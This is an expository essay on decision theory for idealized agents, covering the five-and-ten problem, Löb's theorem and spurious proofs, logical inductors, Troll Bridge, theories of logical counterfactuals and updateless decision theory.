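The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can badly misjudge an act it never takes. An agent that cares only about money may take either $5 or $10, so it should take the $10. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an argument for taking the $5. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always picks whatever pays more, so it infers under this supposition that $5 is more than $10 and concludes that it should take the $5.

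Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that makes a similar mistake by valid logic. The program is given its own source code and the rule that determines its payoff. It spends a long time searching for a proof that taking 5 pays some amount x and taking 10 pays some smaller amount y. If it finds such a proof, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. If the program searches for long enough, it always takes 5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

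The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if it ever proved a statement P, then P would be true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. So the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P's truth only if it can prove P anyway. This is surprising, because we might expect it to be able to prove this for every statement, including those it can't prove.

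Let P be "if the program takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. The program will find it and take 5. The first half of P is then true because taking 5 pays 5. The second half is true because the program does not take 10, and in ordinary logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The program finds the proof and takes 5.

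Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, so further thought won't expose one. They admit that their program is slightly rigged, since it takes 10 by default and 5 only when it finds a proof. A fairer program would look for any proof of what the two acts pay and take the act that pays more. If it tried short proofs first, it would find the genuine proof and take 10. But if we replace the payment rule with one that pays the same amounts and is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly grows, and the program takes 5 again.

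People also make odd predictions about acts they would never perform. If you ask someone what would happen if they took the $5, they might answer that they would have to be blind. This does no harm, because they still see that the $5 is worse. The program, however, makes its absurd prediction about the better act, so it never takes that act.

### Bets that nobody settles

Garrabrant produces the same failure in a logical inductor, without Löb's theorem. Each day the agent compares its expected utilities given that it takes 5 and given that it takes 10, and chooses the act with the higher one. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the inductor's market and spends it all on conditional contracts that keep the expected utility of taking 5 at 5 and of taking 10 at 0. If a contract's condition turns out to be false, the market cancels the contract and refunds the stake.

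The agent takes 5 and gets 5, so the trader's bets about taking 5 are correct, and the market refunds his bets about taking 10 because the agent doesn't take it. He has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may know that taking 10 would pay 10, but they have too little money to move the price, and they can't win any from him because the market refunds their bets too. The agent's forecasts are accurate for every act it takes, so this case satisfies Demski's principle that an agent should not be able to correct its counterfactuals systematically.

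A commenter on Garrabrant's essay suggested giving some of the money to traders who bet that each act has at least a small probability. The reply was that this would only change what the agent expects to do, while the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10. Another commenter pointed out that an inductor would get this example right if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved, since it is easy to prove that taking 10 pays 10. That works for this example, but it doesn't help when the agent can't prove what its acts will pay and has to learn it from experience. Logical inductors are meant for those problems.

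### Exploration that never reaches the act

Exploration solves Garrabrant's version. If the agent occasionally takes 10 regardless of what it believes, the rich trader has to pay and eventually runs out of money. The agent then learns to take 10 on all other days. But Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* gives a problem in which even an agent that explores never observes the act in question.

In a transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $100 and the large box holds $1,000 or nothing. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor presents the real agent with two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes both, the predictor leaves the real large box empty.

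Suppose that LIEDT plays this game many times, exploring at moments that the predictor can foresee and the inductor can't. Whenever the agent really sees a full large box, it takes only that box, since otherwise the predictor would have left it empty. Its probability of one-boxing when it sees a full box therefore approaches 1. Exploration doesn't prevent this, because the agent finds the large box empty on any round when it would have explored by taking two full boxes. It never observes the result of taking both full boxes, because it does so only in the simulation, from which it receives no feedback.

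What the agent expects from taking both boxes therefore depends on the beliefs it started with. If a rich trader bets that taking both would be catastrophic, the agent takes only the large box. If the trader bets that it would be wonderful, the agent is disposed to take both, and so it usually finds the large box empty. The trader never has to pay in either case. If the agent explores on 2% of rounds and chooses each act in half of those, it averages about $991 a round in the first case and about $109 in the second. In the second case it is also nearly certain, bizarrely, that it one-boxes whenever the large box is full, because it has only ever seen a full box when it was about to explore by one-boxing.

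The two agents use the same decision rule and the same method of learning, and neither ever makes a wrong forecast. They still act differently, because their beliefs differ about something that never happens. The CDT=EDT thesis was supposed to remove this kind of freedom, and Demski says that thinking about acts with probability zero played a large part in changing his mind about the thesis.

Demski also noticed that the agent has evidence it isn't using. It could work out that on certain rounds its program would take both boxes if both were full, and observe that on those rounds the large box is empty. This would give it data on the consequences of an act it never actually performs. He had not found an algorithm that learns from such data.

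### What the remedies cost

Even where exploration supplies the data, an agent that must try everything will eventually open one of Demski's red doors. Random trials also fail to measure the effect of being known for an act, as happened with the self-driving cars. By 2021, Demski preferred agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. But such an agent won't test an act that it wrongly believes to be catastrophic, so it can keep some of the false beliefs that exploration was meant to remove.

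Agents that reason by proof can use the chicken rule, which tells an agent to immediately take any act it can prove it will not take. Suppose that a program with this rule proved in the five-and-ten problem that taking 10 pays 0. It can also prove that taking 10 pays 10, and the two proofs together show that it won't take 10. The chicken rule would then make it take 10 and get 10. A proof of the spurious statement no longer makes the statement true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. If the program's logic is consistent, the rule is never triggered, because the program can never prove that it will avoid an act. The drawback is that the agent has to keep itself from knowing what it will do.

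A probabilistic agent can follow a similar rule by taking any act to which it assigns probability zero, or any act whose probability falls below ε. The second version is a form of exploration, and it led LIEDT and LICDT to refuse the blackmailer for a terrible reason.

Another remedy is to give each act a small probability, calculate its conditional expectation, and find the limit as the probability shrinks to zero. In the five-and-ten problem, taking 10 is worth 10 however small its probability, so the limit is 10. In other problems the limit depends on where the small probability comes from. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box with a small probability η. If the predictor foresees every act, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 for any η above zero. If she knows only η, and fills the box with that probability, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000η, which approaches zero as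 η does. When η is exactly zero, the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty with either predictor, so nothing that actually happens shows which limit is correct.

Jessica Taylor developed the idea of limits furthest, in *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. Her agent consults an oracle, a device that answers whether the probability of one event given another is above or below some number. The events can include the behaviour of programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly about the world it is part of, and it must be a limit of slightly inaccurate oracles whose answers are random enough to give every act some probability. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent using any of these nearby oracles does better if it takes the 10, so the nearby oracles must report that the 10 is better. The oracle in the limit gives the same answer, and the agent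 takes the 10 every time without ever having to try the 5. Taylor proves that such an oracle exists using Kakutani's theorem. She compares her method to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, in which each player's strategy must remain a good choice even if the players occasionally slip.

The method can give a bad result when an agent chooses in stages. In one example, the first part of an agent can either accept 0 or pass control to a second part, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. Taylor found an equilibrium in which the first part always passes control and the second always chooses 1/2. The second part avoids 1 because, with the nearby oracles, choosing 1 would make the first part more likely to accept 0. The first part never accepts 0, and would be irrational to do so, but the agent still ends up with 1/2 when it could have had 1. Taylor considers this a serious problem for sequential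 decisions. She also says that if her theory has counterfactuals, they are the worlds with slightly inaccurate oracles in which the agent occasionally takes a worse act. Her agent therefore follows EDT, but it values rejected acts using worlds other than its own.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule leads to a problem of its own, which Demski describes in *Troll Bridge* and credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

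Suppose an agent assigns probability 1 to anything it can prove. It follows the chicken rule, which means it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are tied. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent knows all this and can reason as follows.

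1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10, and suppose that I cross.
2. I give probability 1 to whatever I can prove, so if I have a conditional expectation for crossing, it is −10. Staying is worth 0, so I did not cross because crossing looked better.
3. My program allows only one other reason for crossing, which is that I gave it probability zero and the chicken rule made me cross.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when I cross for that reason, so crossing does pay −10.
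5. A proof that crossing pays −10 would therefore make it true that crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent finds the proof, becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and stays put without weighing the risk. If it were 99% confident that its logic is sound and the bridge therefore safe, crossing would seem to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the argument holds whatever the agent's confidence, and would hold even if the explosion reduced the agent's utility by only a millionth of a unit. According to Demski, a version of LIEDT can cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each round, then discover the proof and never cross again.

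Random exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count it as another bad reason for crossing. Ordinary reinforcement learners, which don't reason about proofs, are less vulnerable. A troll that punishes exploration can keep some of them off the bridge, but a learner that starts out optimistic will cross, be rewarded and keep crossing. The agent that reasons logically refuses to cross, whatever its initial beliefs. Demski sees a catch-22, because agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem, but the rule makes this new proof possible.

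### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has two acts and no troll. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 otherwise. Act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that act 1 pays 10. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent takes act 2. That is reasonable for an agent that requires proof. Strangely, though, the axioms also imply that act 1 would have paid 0, as though taking it would have made arithmetic inconsistent.

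Eisenstat traces this to the inference that if the agent took act 1, its search for a proof must have succeeded. The inference is valid, but it reasons from the act back to the search that caused it, and the do-operator is designed to block such inferences by deleting the arrows into the act. Eisenstat notes that nobody yet has a good equivalent of the do-operator for logic. The same reasoning from effect to cause appears in Troll Bridge, where the agent infers from its crossing that the chicken rule must have made it cross.

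Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* defend the agent, arguing that anyone who knew its source code and saw it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic had broken down and expect an explosion. Another commenter replies that an observer should make this inference but an agent that is still deciding should not, and Demski agrees. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player rejects the winning move, reasoning that only bad players put their queens in danger and that a bad player would bungle the next four moves.

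When questioned, Demski concedes that a player with independent reasons to distrust a move may sensibly take making it as a sign that they will play badly afterwards. He objects to a player whose only reason for thinking the move bad is that making it would show them to be a bad player. He allows that an agent that acts only on proof may have independent reasons to stay off the bridge, since it can never prove that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason because it could have crossed as a calculated risk. This distinction seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version a much stronger objection to EDT than the proof-based one.

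Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems the agent avoids a beneficial act because the act would be a sign of something wrong inside it. He adds that his usual defences of EDT do not work for Troll Bridge. The smoker could avoid the problem by noticing its craving, but the agent at the bridge would have to establish that its own logic is consistent, and no consistent agent of this kind can prove that.

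### Counterfactuals that match without following from the conditionals

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains how an agent could cross. The agent follows CDT in the broad sense and does not calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones. If both kinds of expectation happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, the agent crosses, and the bookmaker in the betting argument has nothing to exploit because the two agree.

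The proof fails at step 3 if the agent chooses by its counterfactual expectation. Suppose there is a proof that crossing has utility −10, and that the agent crosses. Its conditional expectation for crossing must be −10, as before, but its counterfactual expectation can still be 10, so it may have crossed because crossing looked best. The agent therefore can't conclude that the chicken rule was responsible, or that the troll blew up the bridge. Without that conclusion, Löb's theorem can't be applied.

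| Situation | Conditional expectation of crossing | Counterfactual expectation of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a proof that crossing pays −10 | −10 | 10 |
| In fact, with no such proof | 10 | 10 |

The argument no longer produces a proof, so nothing lowers the conditional expectation. The agent crosses and gets 10, which matches both of its expectations. The two expectations differ only in the top row, which describes a situation that never arises. An agent that relies only on conditional expectations assigns −10 to crossing and does not cross.

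The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish every agent that decides differently from EDT. Agents that follow EDT don't cross, so no agent could cross safely, and staying would be correct. The original Troll Bridge is troubling only because the agent seems able to cross safely.

A commenter objected that Demski's agent must be willing to ignore conclusive evidence, since it would still value crossing at 10 even after proving that crossing yields −10. Demski accepts that any solution needs something like this, because the original argument would apply again if the agent's expectations always matched what it could prove. He points out that the agent will never see the proof, so its counterfactuals only have to be capable of disagreeing with logic. The agent could also have learned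 the value of 10 by crossing similar bridges many times. This answers the objection for Troll Bridge. But a proof that a bridge will collapse is normally an excellent reason not to cross it, so an agent built this way needs some principle for when its counterfactuals may contradict a proof. Demski's example doesn't supply one, since he stipulates that the two sets of expectations coincide.

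## Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs under constraints

Demski hoped that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations would come to match through learning, without anyone having to stipulate it. His proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* starts from a change of mind about what a theory of counterfactuals has to provide. Eisenstat had offered Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in the broad sense. Demski long resisted this argument because he thought anyone who relied on logical counterfactuals had to say which ones were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think the theory had to specify them.

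### The analogy with probability

The probability axioms only require a person's probabilities to be consistent, so that someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 gives dry weather 0.7. Two people can satisfy all the axioms and still disagree about how likely rain is. One can then ask which starting beliefs are better, but Demski thinks the inventors of the axioms would have made a mistake if they had tried to settle that first.

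On what he calls the subjective theory of counterfactuals, it was a mistake to look for the correct way to construct a logical counterfactual. Many different counterfactual beliefs may be rational, and the aim is to find the few constraints that rule out irrational ones. Like Dutch books for probability, the Dutch book against mismatched expectations constrains an agent's beliefs without fully determining them.

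Demski is concerned only with counterfactuals that agents use to plan. He thinks counterfactuals in ordinary speech are usually conditional probabilities assessed from another standpoint. Someone who says "if it had rained, we would not have come" is reporting what it would have been reasonable to expect before setting out. He doubts this analysis helps directly with decisions.

### Eisenstat's permissive version

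The most liberal theory of this kind is the one Demski calls permissive CDT, a direction that Eisenstat favoured for some time. Its basic expression is C(A|B), which means "if B were true, A would be true". The central axiom is that

if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.

An agent that believes a drawer would be empty if opened can therefore test the belief by opening it. Other axioms can be added as long as they leave the agent free to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Requiring counterfactuals to obey too much ordinary logic would be risky, since an agent that knew what it would do might then be unable to suppose doing anything else. The agent always takes the act with the best expected result according to its counterfactual beliefs. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration, and it experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to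 get it.

The axiom places no limit on what an agent may believe about acts it doesn't take. Demski rejects the permissive version mainly because it allows counterfactual expectations to differ from conditional ones in ways a bookmaker can exploit. He also suspects that any proof that permissive agents learn well would have to assume they never face problems like Newcomb's. In those problems the payoff of an act depends on which act the agent takes, so experiments alone can't separate the rival hypotheses. A permissive agent that expected to meet such a problem would also have a reason to replace its decision rule beforehand.

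A commenter asked whether C(A|B) should be a proposition at all, or whether an agent should instead have a counterfactual probability for A given B. Demski had hoped to have both, with the probability of the proposition equal to the counterfactual probability. Stalnaker once proposed something similar for ordinary conditionals, namely that the probability of "if A then B" is P(B|A). Write A→B for that conditional. Splitting its probability according to whether B is true gives

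P(B|A) = P(A→B) = P(A→B | B) · P(B) + P(A→B | not B) · P(not B).

If the proposal still holds after the agent learns whether B is true, the first conditional probability on the right is 1 and the second is 0, so the equation reduces to P(B|A) = P(B). For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number (1/3) would then have to equal the probability of a six (1/6). Demski considers the argument "pretty damning" for Stalnaker's proposal and admits that his own version may fail too. The choice affects how an agent learns, because traders in a logical inductor can hold shares in a proposition about an act even after the agent has done something else.

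### Supposing an act as learning it

The inferential version is at the other extreme. To work out what would follow from taking one box, an agent temporarily adds "I take one box" to what it knows, exactly as if it had learned it. An agent that reasons with probabilities conditions on the act, while one that reasons by proof adds the statement to its axioms and sees what it can derive. Demski regards this as the main intuition behind EDT, and it yields a version of EDT for every theory of how to update on information.

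An agent of this kind has no gap for a bookmaker to exploit. But once it has proved that crossing a bridge leads to disaster, it must suppose the disaster whenever it supposes that it crosses, which is enough for the Troll Bridge argument to work. Demski concludes that the inferential version is probably wrong too.

His own proposal, restrictive counterfactual decision theory, adds constraints to the permissive version. The constraints must be strong enough that the counterfactual expectations the agent eventually learns approach its conditional expectations, at least where it gets good feedback, but they must not make the two equal at all times. In particular, a proof of "if B then A" must not be enough to establish C(A|B), or the agent would again refuse to cross the troll's bridge.

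### A repeated Newcomb problem

To see what the extra constraints would have to do, Demski considers an agent that repeatedly plays the version of Newcomb's problem from the betting argument, with a perfect predictor and prizes of 10 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that it will take one box. Under the physical hypothesis, the contents of the boxes are fixed, so one-boxing is worth 10P and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10P. Under the logical hypothesis, they are worth 10 and 1. The agent's beliefs are prices in a logical inductor, and most of the money initially backs the physical hypothesis.

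When the agent is nearly certain to take both boxes, P is close to 0. Two-boxing is then worth about 1 under either hypothesis, and since the agent takes both boxes, the result favours neither.

The physical and logical hypotheses disagree about both acts when the agent is undecided. With P at one half, the physical hypothesis gives payoffs of 5 for one box and 6 for both, but the agent will actually get 10 from one box or 1 from both. The logical hypothesis is right whichever the agent chooses, so it seems that its backers should be able to win money by betting against backers of the physical hypothesis.

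Suppose a trader buys a share in the payoff of one-boxing at 5 and sells a share in the payoff of two-boxing at 6. The agent takes one box and gets 10. By the central axiom, the first share is now worth 10, so the trader gains 5. The agent has also learned that it took one box, so P is now 1. According to the physical hypothesis, two-boxing would then have paid 11, so the price of the second share rises from 6 to 11 and the trader loses 5. Nobody observes what two-boxing would have paid in that round, so the price can stay at 11 forever.

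| What the agent does | Price of one-boxing share | Price of two-boxing share | Trader's gain if both bets stand | Trader's gain if the bet on the untaken act is refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 5 → 10 | 6 → 11 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 |
| Takes both boxes | 5 → 0 | 6 → 1 | −5 + 5 = 0 | 5 |

The same thing happens at any value of P while backers of the physical hypothesis set the prices. Both prices rise by 10(1 − P) if the agent takes one box and fall by 10P if it takes both, so the difference between them is always 1 and equal bets always cancel. Betting on only one of the shares doesn't help either. Its price rises with probability P and falls with probability 1 − P, for an average change of

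P · 10(1 − P) − (1 − P) · 10P = 0.

A trader can therefore profit only by predicting the agent's act better than the market does, and gains nothing from knowing the act's payoff.

Demski tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose in a real logical inductor, but he did not prove that it survives. One reader argued that it might lose, because a share in an untaken act never pays out and its holders can get money for it only by selling it. Backers of the logical hypothesis would not pay 11 for a share they think is worth 1, so the price might settle anywhere between the two. If the price didn't move, they would keep their profit on the act the agent did take. Demski would have been glad to be wrong, but he replied that the richer side would move the price as soon as it saw what the agent had done.

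Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's stubbornness. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis takes one box only as an experiment, so it could reasonably think that the predictor fills the box only when the agent is experimenting, and none of its experiments could show otherwise. Demski agrees that no agent could escape that situation by learning if it were real. But he does not think this justifies a learning method that protects the physical hypothesis in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where an agent that tries both acts should be able to find out which pays more.

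### Refunding bets on acts that never happen

The last column of the table shows how the result would change if the market refunded every bet about an act the agent doesn't take. The trader would keep the gain on the act the agent takes and lose nothing on the other. The backers of the physical hypothesis would then lose 5 in every undecided round. As they ran out of money, the prices would move towards 10 and 1, and the agent would begin to take one box.

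The trader's average gain is 20P(1 − P), which is 5 when P is one half, about 0.2 when P is 1%, and zero when the agent is certain of its act. So refunds help the agent learn only while its act is somewhat unpredictable. They also bring back the weakness in Garrabrant's five-and-ten example, where refunds protected the rich trader, because refunded bets protect any hypothesis about an act the agent never tries. Open bets protect the physical hypothesis when the agent does experiment.

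An ordinary conditional bet would not be enough for Demski's purpose. Traders can build a bet on A given B out of a bet on "A and B" and a second bet that returns their stake if B is false. Once the inductor proves "if B then A", the price of "B and not A" falls to zero, and the conditional probability of A given B becomes 1. The agent would then base its expectations on the proof and refuse to cross the troll's bridge.

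Demski therefore wants a contract that traders can't take apart. It pays if A and B are both true, and returns the stake if B is false. A trader who has seen a proof that crossing leads to disaster could bet on disaster, but would collect only if the agent crossed and the disaster happened. In a comment, Demski says the idea sounds like "a huge hack". Philosophers who treat conditional probability as basic usually still accept the ratio formula wherever the condition has a probability above zero. Demski's proposal departs further from standard probability theory, because the contract's price could differ from the ratio even there. The contract probably wouldn't supply usable values for acts with probability zero, so Demski expects the agent would still need the chicken rule.

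The learning theory of Oesterheld and colleagues also ignores what untaken acts would have yielded, and does not define those rewards. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that yields 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the sure 1/2, the physical setup implies that the other option would have yielded 1. But that option yields 0 every time the agent chooses it. A hypothesis that recommends it and promises 1 therefore fails every test, while one that recommends the sure option and promises 1/2 is always correct. The agent learns to take the 1/2 almost every time.

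The required tests avoid Garrabrant's difficulty. But Demski wants an agent that can decline a test it thinks is too dangerous, so the theory doesn't provide what his proposal lacks.

### What was missing in 2021

Demski wrote in the summary of his essay, "I have not yet concretely constructed any way out." He did not have a list of axioms that would make the logical hypothesis win while letting the agent cross the troll's bridge, and he had not worked out the refundable contract. The essay opens by describing the problem of counterfactuals as mostly settled apart from the mathematics, but he later said that he should have put this more modestly.

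He gave an informal argument for convergence in reply to a reader. If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for some act continued to differ, trying the act would show which was right. For an agent that cared enough about the future, the value of this information would outweigh any short-term loss from trying the act. The agent would therefore try it infinitely often, and the two expectations would converge. The argument assumes that the agent gets adequate feedback about utility and is not kept from experimenting by a fear of traps, which are acts that do irreversible damage.

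Some results about other kinds of learners make the conjecture more plausible. A commenter who works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, pointed out that agents with finitely many hypotheses can learn in trap-free environments that divide into separate episodes. This is not enough for Demski, who has to show that a particular pair of expectations converges in an agent that also reasons about proofs.

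Eisenstat's theorem about when agents keep their own decision rule required feedback on counterfactuals, which an agent acting alone can't get for acts it doesn't take. Demski suggests that a person overseeing an AI system could correct any of its counterfactual expectations that looked badly wrong, which might supply some of this feedback. However, people are poor at judging long-term consequences and would not want to comment on every act the system rejected.

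Another reader doubted that separating counterfactuals from proofs would be enough. If the counterfactuals follow rules of their own, a troll could blow up the bridge whenever those rules were inconsistent, and the original argument would apply to the new system too. Demski answered that the argument fails if the rules are weak enough, which is why he wants so few of them. He conceded that an agent with weak rules might still come to believe in a stronger logic and again refuse to cross. He said he wanted a definition of rationality broad enough to permit crossing, which is a more modest aim than showing that an agent that refuses to cross is irrational.

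### Taylor's nonrealism

Taylor, who developed the conditional oracles, wants to do without logical counterfactuals. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), she imagines a robot that learns that its program is A and then performs act X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. If the robot still thinks it could have done Y, it has to imagine a logically impossible world in which A outputs Y. Taylor argues that nobody has given a good account of such worlds, and that reasoning about them soon leads to a contradiction.

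Under her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there are only the acts the agent takes and the observations it gets, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While the agent is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so several acts are possible from its point of view. It can look for true statements of the form "if I take X, then Q", where "if" is the material conditional, and choose the act for which they guarantee the highest expected utility. Once it knows which act its program produces, all such statements about the other acts are trivially true and no longer useful.

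Taylor accepts that this leads to a kind of relativism. Two agents who know different things will find different possibilities open, so one can't easily judge whether the other chose well. She also accepts that agents of this kind are still vulnerable to the spurious reasoning in the five-and-ten problem.

Taylor, like Demski in his subjective theory, denies that there is one correct set of counterfactuals. Demski was surprised that she combined this denial with the inferential view, since he thinks the two come from very different intuitions. In Taylor's view, the agent can consult only what it can infer from supposing the act. The subjective theory also allows counterfactual beliefs that the agent can't infer this way, just as probability theory allows beliefs that do not follow from the axioms.

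By the time she published the essay, Taylor preferred another solution, which she calls policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had done Y, it would have had a different program and would have seen that program instead of A. The imagined world is then logically consistent, although its past differs from the real world's.

Demski objected that such worlds may be too strange to be useful. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite all this evidence, and worlds containing such programs may be unusual in other ways. Suppose one in ten of these worlds offers far more than the real world does. The agent might then keep going right on about a tenth of rounds because it hopes to be in one of those worlds. Taylor replied that it is even stranger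 to imagine a program that maximises utility and yet picks the obviously worse act. She compared Demski's case to the smoking lesion and acknowledged that she had not yet worked out the theory.

### Leong's circularity

Chris Leong doubts that anyone can explain counterfactuals without already using them. In *$1000 USD prize* (2022), Leong offered the prize for the best essay on this idea. Leong rejects David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as our own, and reasons that counterfactuals must therefore be at least partly a human construction. They might be an unavoidable part of how people make sense of the world, in which case people can only study them while using them, or they might be a tool that people adopted because it was useful. To justify the tool, people have to imagine adopting other ways of thinking and ask how each would perform in various circumstances, and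 both steps use counterfactuals.

Leong considers the objection that needing counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals is different from needing them to understand what counterfactuals are. Leong replies that someone without the concept could manipulate the right symbols but would not understand what they were doing, and could not describe the procedure without saying something like "if given this string, do that". This reply is weaker than the main argument, which is about justification, because the "if" in a rule can be an ordinary conditional. The main argument resembles Goodman's difficulty with the unused match.

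The winning essay, tailcalled's *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), answers that people made up counterfactuals but not causation. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the effects of these differences influence which organisms survive. In a world with causation, selecting agents for achieving certain results favours those that reason causally. This could explain why people think in counterfactuals, without requiring that other possible worlds exist. It does not show which counterfactuals an agent should use when someone predicts its choices.

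Leong does not think circularity makes counterfactuals illegitimate, and compares it to the circularity that some people accept in justifying knowledge generally. Leong's later essay, *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, turns from how to reason within a circular system to whether a particular piece of reasoning within one is correct.

Demski's constraint can survive even if Leong is right, because a bookmaker can compare an agent's two expectations without defining what a counterfactual is.

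## Problems in which the payoff depends on the whole policy

Requiring an agent's counterfactual expectations to match its conditional ones constrains how it compares acts after observing its situation, but doesn't settle whether it should wait until then to choose. An updateless rule chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and evaluates that policy using the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. CDT and EDT can agree completely about a problem while an updateless rule recommends something else.

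Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

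Given tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, under both CDT and EDT. They agree in value, so a bookmaker has no gap to exploit, and more self-knowledge would not change either theory's advice. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Both theories would favour agreeing to pay if someone asked the agent beforehand, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. An updateless agent pays even after it hears that the coin landed tails.

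Updateless rules recommend the same action as EDT in Newcomb's problem, where the better policy is to take one box, and the same action as CDT in XOR Blackmail, where the better policy is to refuse to pay. In counterfactual mugging, their recommendation differs from that of both theories.

### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai described the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and has to return an output. It considers the programs that might describe its world and asks how they would run if S returned Y on input X. It then chooses the Y that maximises

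Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where E ranges over the ways those programs might run, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E on the supposition that S returns Y. The agent does not use X to rule out worlds. It can ignore a world only if nothing there depends on what S returns for X. In counterfactual mugging, the world where the coin landed heads contains Omega's prediction of how S responds to hearing "tails", so that world stays in the calculation.

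UDT still needs a way to construct counterfactuals. To find P_Y, the agent has to know what else would be different if its program returned a different output. Wei Dai assigns this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but does not specify how it would work.

Whether the agent should pay is also disputed. It gains nothing by paying, since the coin has already landed tails. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* calls this a "mixed-upside" case, because the benefits of the policy go to another possible self. One commenter on Nesov's essay defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had withheld the $10,000 because the agent would have refused. The agent would then wish it were disposed to pay. This shows why someone would want the disposition before the toss, but a person who already knows the result can accept that and still keep the $100.

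Another commenter imagines a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability r to meeting No-mega and 1 − r to meeting Omega. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − r) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000r, so paying is better only if r is below about 33%. An updateless agent uses this prior even after it has met Omega. It is natural to object that the agent should use its current probabilities instead, and pointing to what it would have chosen earlier does not answer that objection.

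### Observations that the agent cannot doubt

Until 2019, Demski treated updatelessness as a separate problem that could be solved without changing his account of counterfactuals. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he gives up that view and, with it, the first form of the CDT=EDT thesis.

He had come to think that the thesis depended on representing decision problems as Bayes networks. In the networks he used, an observation is a parent of the agent's state of belief, which is a parent of its act. To work out what the agent should do after an observation, one conditions on the observation being true. The agent must then give zero probability to being in a predictor's simulation where the observation is false. But if Omega predicts the agent by simulating it, a reasonable agent should consider that possibility on hearing that the coin landed tails.

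This also weakens the apparent support for the thesis from LIEDT and LICDT, the two agents built on logical inductors. Demski had seen their agreement as a sign that different approaches were converging on one answer. He now noticed that a logical inductor has no natural way to question its observations either. If one of its traders calculates some digits of π and bets on them, the inductor comes to know those digits and cannot easily suppose that Omega has tampered with the calculation. The inductor also knows its own beliefs very accurately, and the agent's act depends only on those beliefs. These conditions are close to the assumptions of the 2017 theorem, so the agreement is not independent evidence for the thesis.

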